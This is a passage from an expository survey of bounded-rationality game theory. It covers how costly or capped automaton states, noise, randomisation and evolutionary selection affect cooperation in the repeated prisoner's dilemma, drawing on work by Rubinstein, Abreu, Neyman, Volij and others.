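More generally, players who can drop states will not keep any that belong only to an introductory phase, so every state must be part of the cycle. This rules out mutual cooperation altogether. With discounting, the argument is short. Suppose the cycle consists of (C, C) and perhaps (D, D), and take the point in it where player 1's future payoffs are worth least. Call this value w. It is above 1, because player 1 never gets less than 1 and sometimes gets 3.

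- The round just before this point cannot be (D, D). If it were, the point one round earlier would be worth (1 − δ) + δw. That is less than w, so the point worth w would not be the lowest after all.
- The round just before must therefore be (C, C), and at that stage player 1 expects 3(1 − δ) + δw. By defecting, player 1 gets 5 in that round. Player 2's machine then moves to some state, but all its states belong to the cycle, so player 1's future is worth at least w. Defecting brings at least 5(1 − δ) + δw, which is more.

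When every state belongs to the cycle, the harshest punishment available is to send the opponent to the worst point in the cycle, and an opponent who is about to reach that point anyway loses nothing by defecting. For the same reason, any equilibrium of the 1988 model that includes mutual cooperation must have an introductory phase.

Taking turns avoids this problem because each player's worst point is the start of their own turn to cooperate while the other defects, and they are already defecting in the round before it. In the 1986 model, the players therefore either defect in every round or take turns, with each averaging more than they would from mutual defection. When they take turns, their averages add up to 2 and are both above 0 on Rubinstein's scale. In the matrix used here, they add up to 5 and are both above 1.

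Which version suits a situation depends on whether the players can revise their plans. The 1988 model is close to the case of someone who writes a program and hands it over, or signs a contract that is hard to amend. Rubinstein defends the cost by arguing that institutions and abilities decay when people stop using them, which fits the 1986 model better. An army that fights only in the first three rounds is the kind of institution he expects to decay, yet in the 1988 model the players keep it forever.

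### Why a tiny cost has a large effect

Rubinstein and Abreu write that adding a cost causes a "striking discontinuity" in the set of equilibria. The lopsided agreement described earlier, which gives the players averages of 4 and 1.5, is an equilibrium if states are free. If each state has a cost, however small, the closest two patient players can come to that agreement is 3.75 and 1.25, by taking turns in a ratio of three to one.

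Hernández and Solan point out that the same restriction on payoffs holds for every sufficiently small charge per state, as long as the players do not choose their machines at random, so lexicographic preferences are not its cause.

This happens because the standard theory relies heavily on ties. When states have no cost, a Grim player facing another Grim player is indifferent about keeping the punishing state, and the folk theorem requires both players to keep it. Any cost breaks the tie in favor of dropping the state. The player drops it whenever the cost is above zero, so a cost of one millionth has the same effect on Grim as a cost of one tenth.

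A charge of one millionth also means that a Grim player gains only one millionth by dropping the state. If players ignored gains below some small amount ε, as they do in Radner's model and in the ε-equilibria of Kalai and Stanford, two Grim players would keep their threats for any charge smaller than ε, and the effect of the cost would no longer be abrupt. Rubinstein and Abreu's players act on every gain, however small, which is a demanding assumption about people whose limits are the reason for using machines.

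## Which assumptions the costly-state result depends on

Rubinstein and Abreu found that a small cost per state rules out most of the outcomes the folk theorem allows, but players can still take turns, or cooperate after a display of punishment. In their model, players move at the same time in each round, see every action correctly, and choose their machines without randomising, and each player's cost depends only on the states in their own machine. Other theorists have changed these assumptions one at a time, and found that some changes eliminate cooperation altogether while others restore almost every outcome the folk theorem allows.

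### Charging for attention as well as memory

Banks and Sundaram count transitions as well as states, so a player who watches the opponent has a more complex machine than one who doesn't. Suppose payoff still comes first, but between machines with the same payoff and number of states, a player prefers the one with fewer transitions.

Taking turns to defect is then no longer an equilibrium. Each player's machine has two states and three transitions, because a player in "take" has to watch whether the opponent cooperates. But the opponent always cooperates at the right time, so player 1 can switch to a machine that alternates between D and C whatever the opponent does. This machine has only two transitions and still averages 2.5. Once player 1 has stopped watching, player 2 can defect in every round and average 3.

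The same argument works for any pair of machines that react to each other. As the previous section showed, a player can always get the highest available payoff with a machine that copies the opponent's states and ignores the opponent's actions. This machine has only one transition per state, the fewest possible. In equilibrium both players' machines have the same number of states, so a player whose machine reacts to the opponent would prefer the copying machine, which has fewer transitions. Therefore neither machine reacts to the other in equilibrium. Since the players can't affect each other's later actions, each chooses the best one-round reply in every round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

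Watching an opponent takes effort, so it is reasonable for a model to count that effort. Rubinstein and Abreu's players cooperate only because they are willing to watch for defections that never happen, and they are willing to do so only because the model doesn't count the effort of watching.

### When one player moves first

Piccione and Rubinstein (1993), in *Finite automata play a repeated extensive game*, count only states, but let the players move in turn within each round. Osborne and Rubinstein use an example in which player 1 first decides whether to trust player 2. If player 1 opts out, the round ends. Otherwise, player 2 can honour that trust or exploit it.

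| | Player 2 honours trust | Player 2 exploits trust |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 trusts | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 opts out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

In a single round, player 2 would exploit any trust, so player 1 opts out, and player 1 gets 2 while player 2 gets 0. Both would do better if player 1 trusted player 2 and player 2 honoured that trust.

Suppose first that the players choose at the same time, so that player 1 sees player 2's choice even after opting out. Patient players can then reach 3 and 1, as they do with the four-state machine in the dilemma. For the first few rounds, player 1 opts out and player 2 chooses "exploit", then player 1 trusts and player 2 honours. Player 2 needs separate states for the opening because player 1's machine checks what player 2 chooses there. Osborne and Rubinstein report that, with lexicographic preferences, patient players can repeat any finite sequence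 of these two outcomes.

If the players move in turn, player 2 doesn't act at all in a round where player 1 opts out, so player 1 has nothing to check. This leaves three possibilities for the rounds in which player 1 does trust player 2:

- If player 2 always honours trust, one state is enough for player 2. Player 1 then needs only one state too, and always trusts. But player 2 would do better to exploit an opponent who always trusts.
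- If player 2 sometimes honours trust and sometimes exploits it, player 1 takes the same action while player 2 takes different ones. The rule that players change their actions together excludes this.
- If player 2 always exploits trust, player 1 does better by opting out.

The only equilibrium therefore gives the players payoffs of 2 and 0 in every round. *Finite automata play a repeated extensive game* proves more generally that if the players move in turn and see all earlier moves, they repeat a single equilibrium of the stage game forever.

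So the opening display works only if the opponent can see it. This matters for applications because people often move in turn. For example, a lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

### Simplifying only when it is safe

When two Grim players meet, each drops the unused threat without considering how the opponent might respond. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, assumes players are more careful. Two machines form what Chen calls a lean equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium when only payoffs count and neither player can switch to a simpler machine without destroying that equilibrium.

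Two Grim players meet this condition. A simpler machine would have only one state and would have to always cooperate to get the same payoff. The opponent would then gain by defecting, so the new pair would not be in Nash equilibrium. Each player therefore keeps the second state, which punishes defection.

Chen proves that every equilibrium of Rubinstein and Abreu's kind is also a lean equilibrium, but many other lean equilibria exist. For example, the players can alternate between (C, C) and (D, C), which gives player 1 an average of 4 and player 2 an average of 1.5. Player 2 cooperates in every round and could do so with one state, but a one-state machine could not track whether it was player 1's turn to defect, so player 1 would defect every time. Chen shows that arrangements like this are lean equilibria if the state for permanent punishment is not counted.

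Chen's condition is hard to justify if the players choose their machines once and at the same time, because the opponent can't respond to a simplification. It makes more sense if the opponent can find out about the change and adjust. A government might keep an idle army because its neighbours would notice if the army were gone, but a player whose machine is private has no such reason to keep an idle state.

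### Paying for forecasts

Eliaz doesn't penalize players for using complex machines, but assumes that they prefer simple forecasts of the opponent's machine. He gives the example of an intelligence officer whose report passes through many people before it reaches the chief of staff. The more complicated the report, the more likely someone is to distort it on the way.

He counts a forecast as more complex if it has more transitions between different states, or more states in which the opponent's next state depends on the player's action. Two machines pass his test if they are best replies to each other and neither player could have found a best reply from a simpler forecast.

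Two Grim players fail this test in the game of chicken, but they pass it in the prisoner's dilemma if they are patient. Any forecast simpler than Grim omits the link between the player's own defection and the punishment. A player who believed such a forecast would defect, which is not a best reply to Grim, so the player has to know about the threat to choose correctly.

Taking turns fails the test because player 1 could replace the correct forecast with a one-state forecast, in which the opponent always defects, and lose nothing. Player 1's machine starts in "take" and stays there as long as the opponent defects, so it is also a best reply to an opponent who always defects.

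Eliaz proves that sufficiently patient players in the prisoner's dilemma must either cooperate in every round or defect in every round. This is almost the reverse of the result when players' own states are costly, where Rubinstein and Abreu's players can take turns, or cooperate after an opening display, but cannot cooperate from the start. An unused threat survives in Eliaz's model because it adds no cost for the player who makes it, and the player who has to forecast it needs the information.

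### Choosing machines at random

Hernández and Solan charge players for each state and also let them choose their machines at random. They prove that the folk theorem then holds again for two players. As the charge per state approaches zero, the players can get as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give each more than their minmax payoff in pure strategies, and the total cost of their machines also approaches zero.

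Randomising has some effect even if the number of states only breaks ties between equal payoffs. In one of Hernández and Solan's examples, each player has three actions, A, B and D. Both get 0 if either plays D. Otherwise, each gets 1 if their actions match, while player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2 if they differ. Without randomisation, the players cannot mix (1, 1) with (3, 2), because one of them would have to change actions while the other did not. Hernández and Solan let each player choose A or B with equal probability after a long opening punishment. Each then repeats the action that the other chose, which gives average payoffs close to 2 and 1.5. Neither player knows in advance which action the other will choose, so neither can save states by preparing for only one.

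Their construction for the dilemma uses payoffs in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Suppose the players want to repeat this six-round cycle:

(D, D), (C, C), (C, C), (C, D), (C, D), (C, D)

Player 1 averages 7/6 and player 2 averages 19/6. Rubinstein and Abreu's result rules out this cycle because player 1 keeps cooperating when player 2 changes from C to D. Hernández and Solan put two long phases in front of it, whose length depends on a number k:

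1. **Punishment.** Both players defect for k³ rounds.
2. **Babbling.** They cooperate for k rounds, defect for k rounds, and repeat this k times. They then cooperate for k + 1 more rounds.
3. **Regular play.** They repeat the six-round cycle forever.

In the 2010 version of their paper, Hernández and Solan compare this to a meeting between two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk for a long time, and then get down to business.

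The opening punishment keeps the punishing states in use, as before, and most later deviations send the opponent's machine back to it. Each player saves states by reusing some of the babbling phase's states in the six-round cycle. A few of these states have to accept either action, because the opponent plays one during babbling and the other during the cycle. In those states, the machine cannot punish a deviation immediately.

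Player 1 might try to exploit this. In the last three rounds of the cycle, player 1 is supposed to cooperate while player 2 defects. If player 1 defects instead, player 2's machine treats the defection as part of the babbling phase and continues from there. Babbling gives player 1 an average of about 2, which is much better than 7/6. But to stay in the babbling phase, player 1 has to switch from D to C in the same round as player 2's machine, so player 1 needs to know which part of the phase the machine has returned to.

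Player 2 hides this by randomising among about k/4 machines that play identically as long as nobody deviates, but return to different parts of the babbling phase if player 1 defects. If player 1 changes actions in the wrong round, the machine goes back to the start and punishes for another k³ rounds. Player 1 can then guess again, but needs roughly k³ more states to get through the punishment and remember which guess failed.

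With k = 400, for example, each player's machine has about 64.3 million states. Exploiting one more of the opponent's possible machines would raise a player's expected payoff by at most 12/k, or 0.03, but would require about 64 million extra states. If each state reduces the payoff by 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the extra states reduce it by 0.032, which is more than the player could gain. At the same rate, the original machine reduces the payoff by only about 0.03 in total, too little for the player to gain by abandoning the agreement and using a smaller machine.

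This construction needs both changes to the model. If the number of states mattered only for breaking ties, a player could build an enormous machine that tried every guess in turn. If players could not randomise, each would know where the other's machine could not punish. Hernández and Solan do not know which payoffs players can reach if they randomise but the number of states only breaks ties, so a different construction might still restore the folk theorem in that case.

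Rubinstein and Abreu objected that randomising is complex, so players with bounded rationality might avoid it. Hernández and Solan reply that the person who chooses the machine may not have the same limits as the person who carries it out. Their example is employers who train salespeople and buyers. Training is costly, and employees then follow the instructions they learned. A salesperson meets buyers from different firms with different training, and so faces a mixture of machines even if no firm randomises.

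That is a good reason to allow mixtures, but the construction is still a poor description of limited players. In the example above, the machines defect for 64 million rounds before doing anything else, which is harmless only because a finite opening doesn't affect the long-run average. Hernández and Solan call their machines "outrageously large". Their theorem shows that costly memory doesn't always restrict payoffs, but it doesn't show that people with small memories could reach the payoffs it restores.

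### When players misread each other

Now suppose that each player gets a private signal of the opponent's action, and that the signal is occasionally wrong. As shown earlier, two tit-for-tat players then average a payoff of only 2.25 per round, however rare the errors are. Two Grim players eventually defect forever.

Another two-state machine does much better. It follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected:

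| State | Action | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | C | c | d |
| d | D | d | c |

Win-stay, lose-shift differs from tit-for-tat only in state d. After defecting, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation if the opponent cooperated, while win-stay, lose-shift does so if the opponent also defected.

Suppose both players follow this rule and player 1 misreads a single C as a D in round 1:

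| Round | Player 1's state | Player 2's state | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | d | c | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | d | d | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | c | c | C, C | 3, 3 |

In round 2, player 1 defects and gets 5, so player 1 stays in d. Player 2 gets 0 and moves to d. Both defect in round 3, and the low payoff returns both machines to cooperation at the same time, although neither player knows that there was an error.

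If each player independently misreads 1% of the opponent's actions, two win-stay, lose-shift players average about 2.95. Whether they are in equilibrium depends on the lone defector's payoff. Against this rule, a player who always defects gets that payoff in half the rounds and 1 in the other half. With the payoff of 5 used here, always defecting averages 3, slightly more than 2.95, so the pair is not in equilibrium. With Hernández and Solan's payoff of 4, always defecting averages only 2.5, while two win-stay, lose-shift players average 2.94, and no other two-state machine does better against the rule at this error rate.

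Errors also solve the problem of idle threats, because each player is in state d in about 3% of rounds and needs it to restore cooperation. A player who dropped it and always cooperated would average only 1.5, because an opponent who misread one action would start defecting, get 5 or 4 each time, and keep defecting until the next error.

Win-stay, lose-shift can therefore survive a charge for states without any opening display. When a lone defector gets 4, the best one-state machine always defects, and switching to it lowers the payoff by 0.44. A larger machine could gain very little, because even a player who always knew the opponent's state could average no more than 2.98. So at a 1% error rate, two win-stay, lose-shift players are in equilibrium for any charge between about 0.04 and 0.44 per state, even if they can choose machines of any size.

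### When selection chooses the machines

Players may also end up with a machine because successful machines spread through a population, without anyone working out a best reply. The usual test is evolutionary stability. A machine is evolutionarily stable if a small group using any other machine does worse in a population where almost everyone uses it.

*In Defense of Defect* (Volij, 2002) applies this test to the machine game with lexicographic preferences and finds that only the one-state machine that always defects is evolutionarily stable. The four-state machine from the previous section shows why. If everyone in a population uses it, any two players defect for three rounds and then cooperate forever. Suppose some players switch to a machine that defects for three rounds and then cooperates whatever the opponent does. It also has four states, and play is the same whichever of the two machines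 meet, so it can spread. But it never punishes defection, so once it is common, players who always defect do better than everyone else.

In Volij's proof, every machine with two or more states has a counterpart of the same size that makes the same moves when the two meet but ignores what the opponent does. The population can drift from the original machine to its counterpart, and machines that always defect then take over. Something similar happens when transitions are costly, except that players then stop responding to their opponents to save effort rather than by chance.

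Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson had reached almost the opposite conclusion in 1992. According to Volij, machines that are stable in their sense cooperate in almost every round. Both tests put payoff before complexity, but at different stages. Binmore and Samuelson first average a machine's payoff against the whole population, and compare the number of states only if two machines have the same average. In the standard test, complexity breaks ties within each match, so saving one state in the common matches can outweigh a lower payoff in the rare ones.

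Volij illustrates the difference with two machines. The first has three states: it cooperates until the opponent has defected twice, and then defects forever. The second has two states: it defects until the opponent cooperates, and then cooperates forever. The average payoffs in the dilemma are:

| | Against the three-state machine | Against the two-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Three-state machine | 3 | 3 |
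| Two-state machine | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a small share ε of the population has the two-state machine and the rest have the three-state machine. The three-state machine averages 3 and the two-state machine averages 3 − 2ε, so Binmore and Samuelson's test favours the three-state machine, however small ε is. Under the standard test, the two-state machine can invade, because it does equally well in almost every match and has one fewer state.

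An actual charge per state makes the disagreement look smaller, at least in this example. With a charge of 0.001 per state, the two-state machine saves 0.001 and loses 2ε, where ε is its share of the population. It can spread while it is very rare, but stops when its share reaches 0.05%. The three-state machine therefore fails the standard test, because it cannot keep every invader out, even though 99.95% of the population would still use it.

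Volij objects that Binmore and Samuelson's preferences are discontinuous. A player prefers the three-state machine if there are any two-state players, however few, but prefers the two-state machine if there are none. A machine can therefore pass their test without being in Nash equilibrium with itself, which is impossible under the standard test. The objection is sound as a point about consistency, but it doesn't settle how selection works in a real population, where a very small saving may matter less than an occasional bad match.

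Volij also describes a 1996 result by David Cooper, who uses a weaker test that lets other machines survive in the population as long as they do no better than the original. Under this test, with a small positive charge per state, any average payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation can be approximately stable. Cooper attributed the difference from Binmore and Samuelson's result to the positive charge. Volij attributes it to the choice of test, because Cooper's test gives a similar range of outcomes when the number of states only breaks ties between machines with equal payoffs, while the standard test leaves only permanent defection in either case.

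Defection also wins in Volij's model of a population that changes over time. Machines can have no more than a fixed number of states. In each period, every player samples the machines others used in the previous period and switches to a best reply, choosing at random if there are several. Volij proves that the whole population ends up always defecting. In any other equilibrium, at least one player has another machine that does equally well, so these random choices eventually break up the equilibrium. When everyone always defects, the best reply is unique, so nobody switches.

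These results assume that machines never make mistakes. In 1990, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin studied a version with errors. Volij reports that they found the cooperative payoff to be the only stable one, under a particular assumption about how players rank the likelihood of different mistakes. Errors make drift less harmless because a machine that ignores defections and one that punishes them play the same way only until somebody defects by mistake.

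## When the number of states is capped: cooperation with a known last round

Under a state cap, using more states doesn't reduce a player's payoff, but no machine can have more than a fixed number of them. A Grim player therefore has no reason to drop the unused punishment state. A cap matters most when both players know which round is last. In standard theory, both players then defect in every round, by backward induction. But a player must count the rounds to defect at exactly the right moment, and a machine can count only by using states. All payoffs in this section are undiscounted.

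### Too few states to count the rounds

Suppose player 2 uses Grim in a game of 100 rounds. If player 1 also uses Grim, each gets 300 in total. Player 1 could get 302 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last.

That plan takes 100 states. As long as player 2 cooperates, player 1's machine receives the same input, C, in every round. If the machine returned to an earlier state, it would repeat a loop of states from then on, and its state in round 100 would be one it had already used for cooperating. To cooperate 99 times and then defect, it must therefore be in a different state in every round. In a game of T rounds, the same plan takes T states.

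With 99 states, the latest that player 1 can first defect is round 99. Defecting then earns 5 in round 99 and 1 in round 100, the same total as cooperating in both. Starting a round earlier earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 instead of 9, and each earlier round adds 2 to the loss. So two Grim players are in Nash equilibrium whenever the cap on each player's states is at least two but less than T. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the same condition in describing Neyman's work. The cap blocks backward induction at its first step, because neither player can defect in the last round without also defecting earlier.

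The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* make the same claim for tit-for-tat, with any cap from 2 to T − 1, but it holds only for some payoffs. In the matrix used here, a player can gain against tit-for-tat with only 50 states, by cooperating 49 times, defecting once and then repeating the sequence. The player gets 5 for each defection, in rounds 50 and 100, 0 in round 51 when the opponent retaliates, and 3 in the other 97 rounds. The total is 301, compared with 300 for cooperating throughout. If a lone defector gets 4, as in the matrix Yue and Mengrui use for the same material in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, the total is only 299 and the claim holds. The same deviation fails against grim, which defects in every round after the opponent's first defection.

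Capping only one player's states can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose player 1 can have at most 97 states and player 2 can have any number. Player 1 uses Grim. Player 2 also plays Grim for 99 rounds but defects in round 100, so player 2 gets 302 and player 1 gets 297. Player 1 would like to defect first, but with 97 states it cannot wait beyond round 97. Defecting then would bring 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 over the last four rounds, while continuing with Grim brings 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a similar pair in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff. That player uses tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

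### Cooperation with more states than rounds

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Neyman's 1985 paper, shows that capping the number of states can make cooperation possible in a game of T rounds, even when the cap is above T. A machine with T states can already count to the end of the game. For any positive whole number k, if the game is long enough and both players' caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation. For example, if k = 3 and a million rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply, the caps could be anything from 100 to 10¹⁸, and each player would average at least about 2.67, compared with 3 from constant cooperation.

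In equilibria of this kind, the players give each other so much to remember that they have no states left for counting. The computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis used such a construction in 1994. The University of Illinois slides outline it as follows:

1. Each player draws a random sequence of C's and D's, called a business card, and plays it in the opening rounds.
2. The players spend the same number of rounds evening out any difference in their scores.
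3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. They both play a combination of the two cards, then return to step 3.

If either player departs from this plan, the other defects for the rest of the game.

The players combine the cards by cooperating wherever the cards match and defecting wherever they differ. If the cards are C, D, D, C and C, C, D, D, both players play C, D, C, D. Since they should always take the same action, any mistake is immediately visible, and neither player earns more than the other.

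Each player can build their own card into their machine, but has to be ready for any card the partner might draw. If the partner always used the same card, a player could build that in as well and use the remaining states to count. The players also have to repeat the combined card throughout the game. If they played it only once, a machine would not have to store the partner's card afterwards, and a single set of counting states would work for every card.

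Evening out the scores keeps players choosing their cards at random. Against a random card, a player who defects throughout the exchange averages 3 per round, and one who cooperates throughout averages 1.5. Without the correction, both players would choose a card of all D's and have nothing to remember.

A made-up example shows how the states run out. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and each card has ten letters, so the opening takes 20 rounds. The players then repeat a loop of 1,000 rounds, with 989 rounds of cooperation, one joint defection to mark the start of the combined card, and ten rounds for the card itself. The game ends during the cooperative part of the tenth loop. To get through the loop, the machine needs a separate set of 1,000 states for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cards. That makes 1,024,000 states, more than a hundred times the number of rounds.

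Suppose the cap leaves no states to spare, and a player wants to defect in round 10,000 if the partner has drawn one particular card. The machine must distinguish the ten loops, which takes about 9,000 more states. The player can free these only by giving up the states used for nine other cards.

If the partner draws one of those nine, the player gets the first combined card wrong and the partner defects for the remaining 9,000 or so rounds, which lowers the player's total payoff by nearly 18,000. Each card has a probability of 1/1,024, so the change has an expected gain of about 0.002 and an expected loss of more than 150. Players who keep to the plan average about 2.99 per round.

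### How far the result extends

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis needed a cap on only one of the players. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives their condition exactly. For any ε above zero, let

c = ε / (12(1 + ε)).

If at least one player has fewer than 2^(cT) states and the number of rounds T is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε. For ε = 0.1, c is about 0.0076, so the limit is about 6 × 10²² states in a game of 10,000 rounds but only about 190 in a game of 1,000 rounds. In the shorter game, two Grim players can already cooperate in every round with caps of up to 999. For this ε, the limit exceeds the number of rounds only in games longer than about 1,400 rounds.

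In his 1997 survey, Neyman extends the result from cooperation to a range of payoffs. For the prisoner's dilemma, the smaller cap must grow without limit as the games get longer, but more slowly than exponentially in T. A cap of T⁵ meets this condition, but a cap of 2^(T/100) does not. The larger cap can be any size. Players in long games can then get as close as they like to any feasible average payoffs that give each of them at least 1.

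This is the same set of payoffs as in the folk theorem. It includes the payoffs from the lopsided agreement that gives one player 4 and the other 1.5, and from permanent mutual defection, which requires only one state per player. A cap therefore explains how players could cooperate in a finite game, but it also allows too many equilibria, as in the infinite game.

For other two-player games, Neyman's theorem also requires some feasible outcome that gives each player more than their minmax payoff. He shows why with this game, in which player 1 chooses the row:

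| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 can always get 1 by choosing Bottom, and can never get more. Both players would accept Top and Right in every round, which gives 1 and 3. But with enough states, player 2 can wait until the last round in which player 1 chooses Top, then switch to Left and get 4. In the dilemma, a player can tolerate such a loss because earlier cooperation has brought more than the minmax payoff. Here, player 1 has no such surplus, so does better choosing Bottom throughout. Every equilibrium then gives both players an average of 1.

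In some games, players can hold an opponent to the minmax payoff only by playing unpredictably, and the larger cap matters too. For any two-player game, Neyman shows that the equilibrium payoffs converge to the folk theorem's set if the smaller cap grows without limit and the logarithm of the larger cap becomes negligible compared with both the smaller cap and T. His 1998 paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that payoffs converge to the same set when the length of the game and both caps are at least n and one cap grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

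Later work simplified the opening exchange. *Communication and Automata* (Urbano and Hernandez, 2001) uses the smallest set of messages that still lets the players coordinate. *Codification schemes and finite automata* (Hernandez and Urbano, 2008) uses coding theory to improve the limits on machine size in Neyman's 1998 paper.

### Why exponentially many states bring back defection

If the caps are large enough, the machines can carry out every plan an unlimited player could, and the standard argument for defection applies again.

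A reduced strategy has one instruction for each sequence of moves that the opponent could have made so far. Over T rounds, the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1.

A machine with one state for each sequence of the opponent's past moves can therefore carry out any reduced strategy. It starts in the state for the empty sequence. After each move by the opponent, it goes to the state for the sequence with that move added. For ten rounds, it needs 1,023 states.

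About half of these states are unnecessary, just as four states were enough for the seven instructions of the three-round game. The first T − 1 rounds take 2^(T−1) − 1 states, and one more makes both actions available in the last round, for a total of 2^(T−1), or 512 for ten rounds. Halpern reports that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis found the same threshold, with both players defecting in every round in equilibrium if each has at least 2^(T−1) states.

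| Rounds | Largest cap at which two Grim players are in equilibrium | Cap at which players must always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 512 |
| 20 | 19 | 524,288 |
| 100 | 99 | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ |

Neyman proves a similar result for any finite game that players repeat T times. For each game there is a constant c such that, if every cap is at least e^(cT), the equilibrium payoffs are the same as without caps.

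These results leave a wide gap between the caps known to allow cooperation and those known to rule it out. With 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's condition covers caps below about 6 × 10²², while the counting argument applies only to caps of about 10³⁰¹⁰ or more. In a ten-round game, a cap of 100 is too large for two Grim players to be in equilibrium and too small for the counting argument. The theorems about long games do not settle this case either.

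### Clocks, mistakes and short games

The assumption that players cannot count to T is implausible when T is small. Two Grim players are in equilibrium in a ten-round game only if neither can have ten states, yet almost anyone can count to ten. The memory-filling construction does not solve this problem in so short a game, because the players would spend most of the rounds exchanging cards and evening out their scores. A player could more plausibly lose count in a game of 10,000 rounds, but few people would play one that long.

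Neyman mentions machines whose action depends on the round number as well as the state, as if the player could see a clock and didn't need memory to keep count. With such machines, cooperation disappears whatever the caps are, because the usual argument about the last round of cooperation applies again. A player due to cooperate in that round could keep the same states and transitions but defect in every state from then on, which takes no extra states.

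The explanation therefore works only if players have to count the rounds themselves. It doesn't apply to anyone who can check a calendar or a scoreboard, however poor their memory. This seems to me a more serious limitation than the size of the machines, since real deadlines usually come with a date.

Random transitions can also partly replace counting. In the 100-round game against Grim, suppose player 1 uses a 99-state machine with random transitions. It cooperates in 98 states and defects in the last, but in one of the cooperating states it stays put with probability 1/2 each round. The machine first defects in round 99 with probability 1/2, for no gain, and in round 100 with probability 1/4, for a gain of 2. Otherwise the game ends before it defects. The expected gain is 0.5, so two Grim players capped at 99 states are no longer in equilibrium. Neyman thinks his own, more elaborate equilibrium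 remains an equilibrium when players can use machines with random actions or transitions.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this kind of cooperation usually comes from "exhausting" the machine with a complex pattern, which will collapse if there is any noise. The business-card example has this weakness. If each player misreads one action in 10,000, the chance of finishing the game without an error is only about 14%, and almost any error leads to defection for the rest of the game. Grim is just as fragile, but a milder punishment could fix that. Forgiveness helps less in the business-card example, because a player who has stored the wrong card will get the combined card wrong in every loop.

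Yue and Mengrui call Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's result "fragile" for a different reason. A player with a larger machine can get a higher payoff. The possible gain is small. Against Grim, it totals 2, or 0.02 per round over 100 rounds. But a player would add a state if doing so reduced their payoff by less than this gain, and the model includes no reason why they can't.

### Perceptrons with a known last round

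In the finite game, a player using a finite machine and one using a perceptron can also cooperate in almost every round in equilibrium, if the machine and the perceptron are simple enough and the game is long enough. This holds even if the machine has more than T states. Two players using sufficiently simple perceptrons can cooperate in most rounds.

A perceptron that reads both players' actions in only the last n rounds may be unable to distinguish the last round from earlier ones. After n rounds of mutual cooperation, its inputs are all C's, and they stay that way while mutual cooperation lasts. If it cooperates in round n + 1, it must therefore cooperate in every later round until the other player defects. To defect for the first time in round T, it would have to read at least T − 1 rounds. Reading one round is enough to play Grim, so if both players can read only fewer than T − 1 rounds,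 both playing Grim is an equilibrium, for the same reason as when both have fewer than T states.

In this example, the limit has to apply to the number of inputs, because limiting only the number of perceptrons would not stop a player from detecting the last round. A single perceptron that reads the whole history can give each of the opponent's past cooperations a weight of 1 and defect once the total exceeds T − 2, which first happens in round T.

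### Doubt and tolerance as alternatives

*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* explains cooperation by players' uncertainty about each other rather than by their limited memories. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a small chance that player 2 always plays tit-for-tat. Even if player 2 is a calculating player, it can gain by acting like a tit-for-tat player for most of the game, because an early defection would reveal that it isn't one and end player 1's cooperation. This explanation works even if both players always know which round they are in.

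Radner explains this cooperation by assuming that players ignore small gains. Two Grim players in a 100-round game can each gain only an average of 0.02 per round by defecting in the last round, so they are in ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.02. The gain looks larger to a player who has reached round 100 and is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 5. Theorists therefore distinguish between gains judged from the start of the game and gains judged at the moment of defecting.

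*Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) studies both versions for players who differ in patience and in how much they gain by defecting. The players punish a first defection for a limited time and a second one until the end of the game. The first punishment must last long enough to cancel the gain from defecting, but end early enough for the injured player to want to cooperate again. With the payoffs used here and no discounting, one round of punishment is enough, because defecting and then being punished earns 5 + 1, which is no more than the 3 + 3 from cooperating twice. At least two rounds must remain after the punishment, so the players can resume cooperation only if the first defection comes by round T − 3. These strategies are far simpler than an exchange of business cards and can recover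 from a single defection.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) compares all three explanations and observes that in each one players cooperate because they lack either memory, information or strict rationality. This account is incomplete for memory, since the same caps also allow one player to exploit the other for most of the game.

The explanations imply different behavior near the end of the game. Two Grim players whose caps are below T cooperate through the last round. Calculating players who are only imitating tit-for-tat stop cooperating shortly before the last round. Players who ignore small gains may do either, depending on how they judge the gain. Showing players how many rounds remain, a test Halpern and Pass suggest, would also help distinguish the explanations. Cooperation that depended on a state cap would break down, while cooperation based on doubt or tolerance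 could continue.

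## When one player has more states than the other

Extra states gain a player only 2 points against Grim in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Theorists study the value of a larger machine in matching pennies, where a player loses every round if the opponent can predict its moves.

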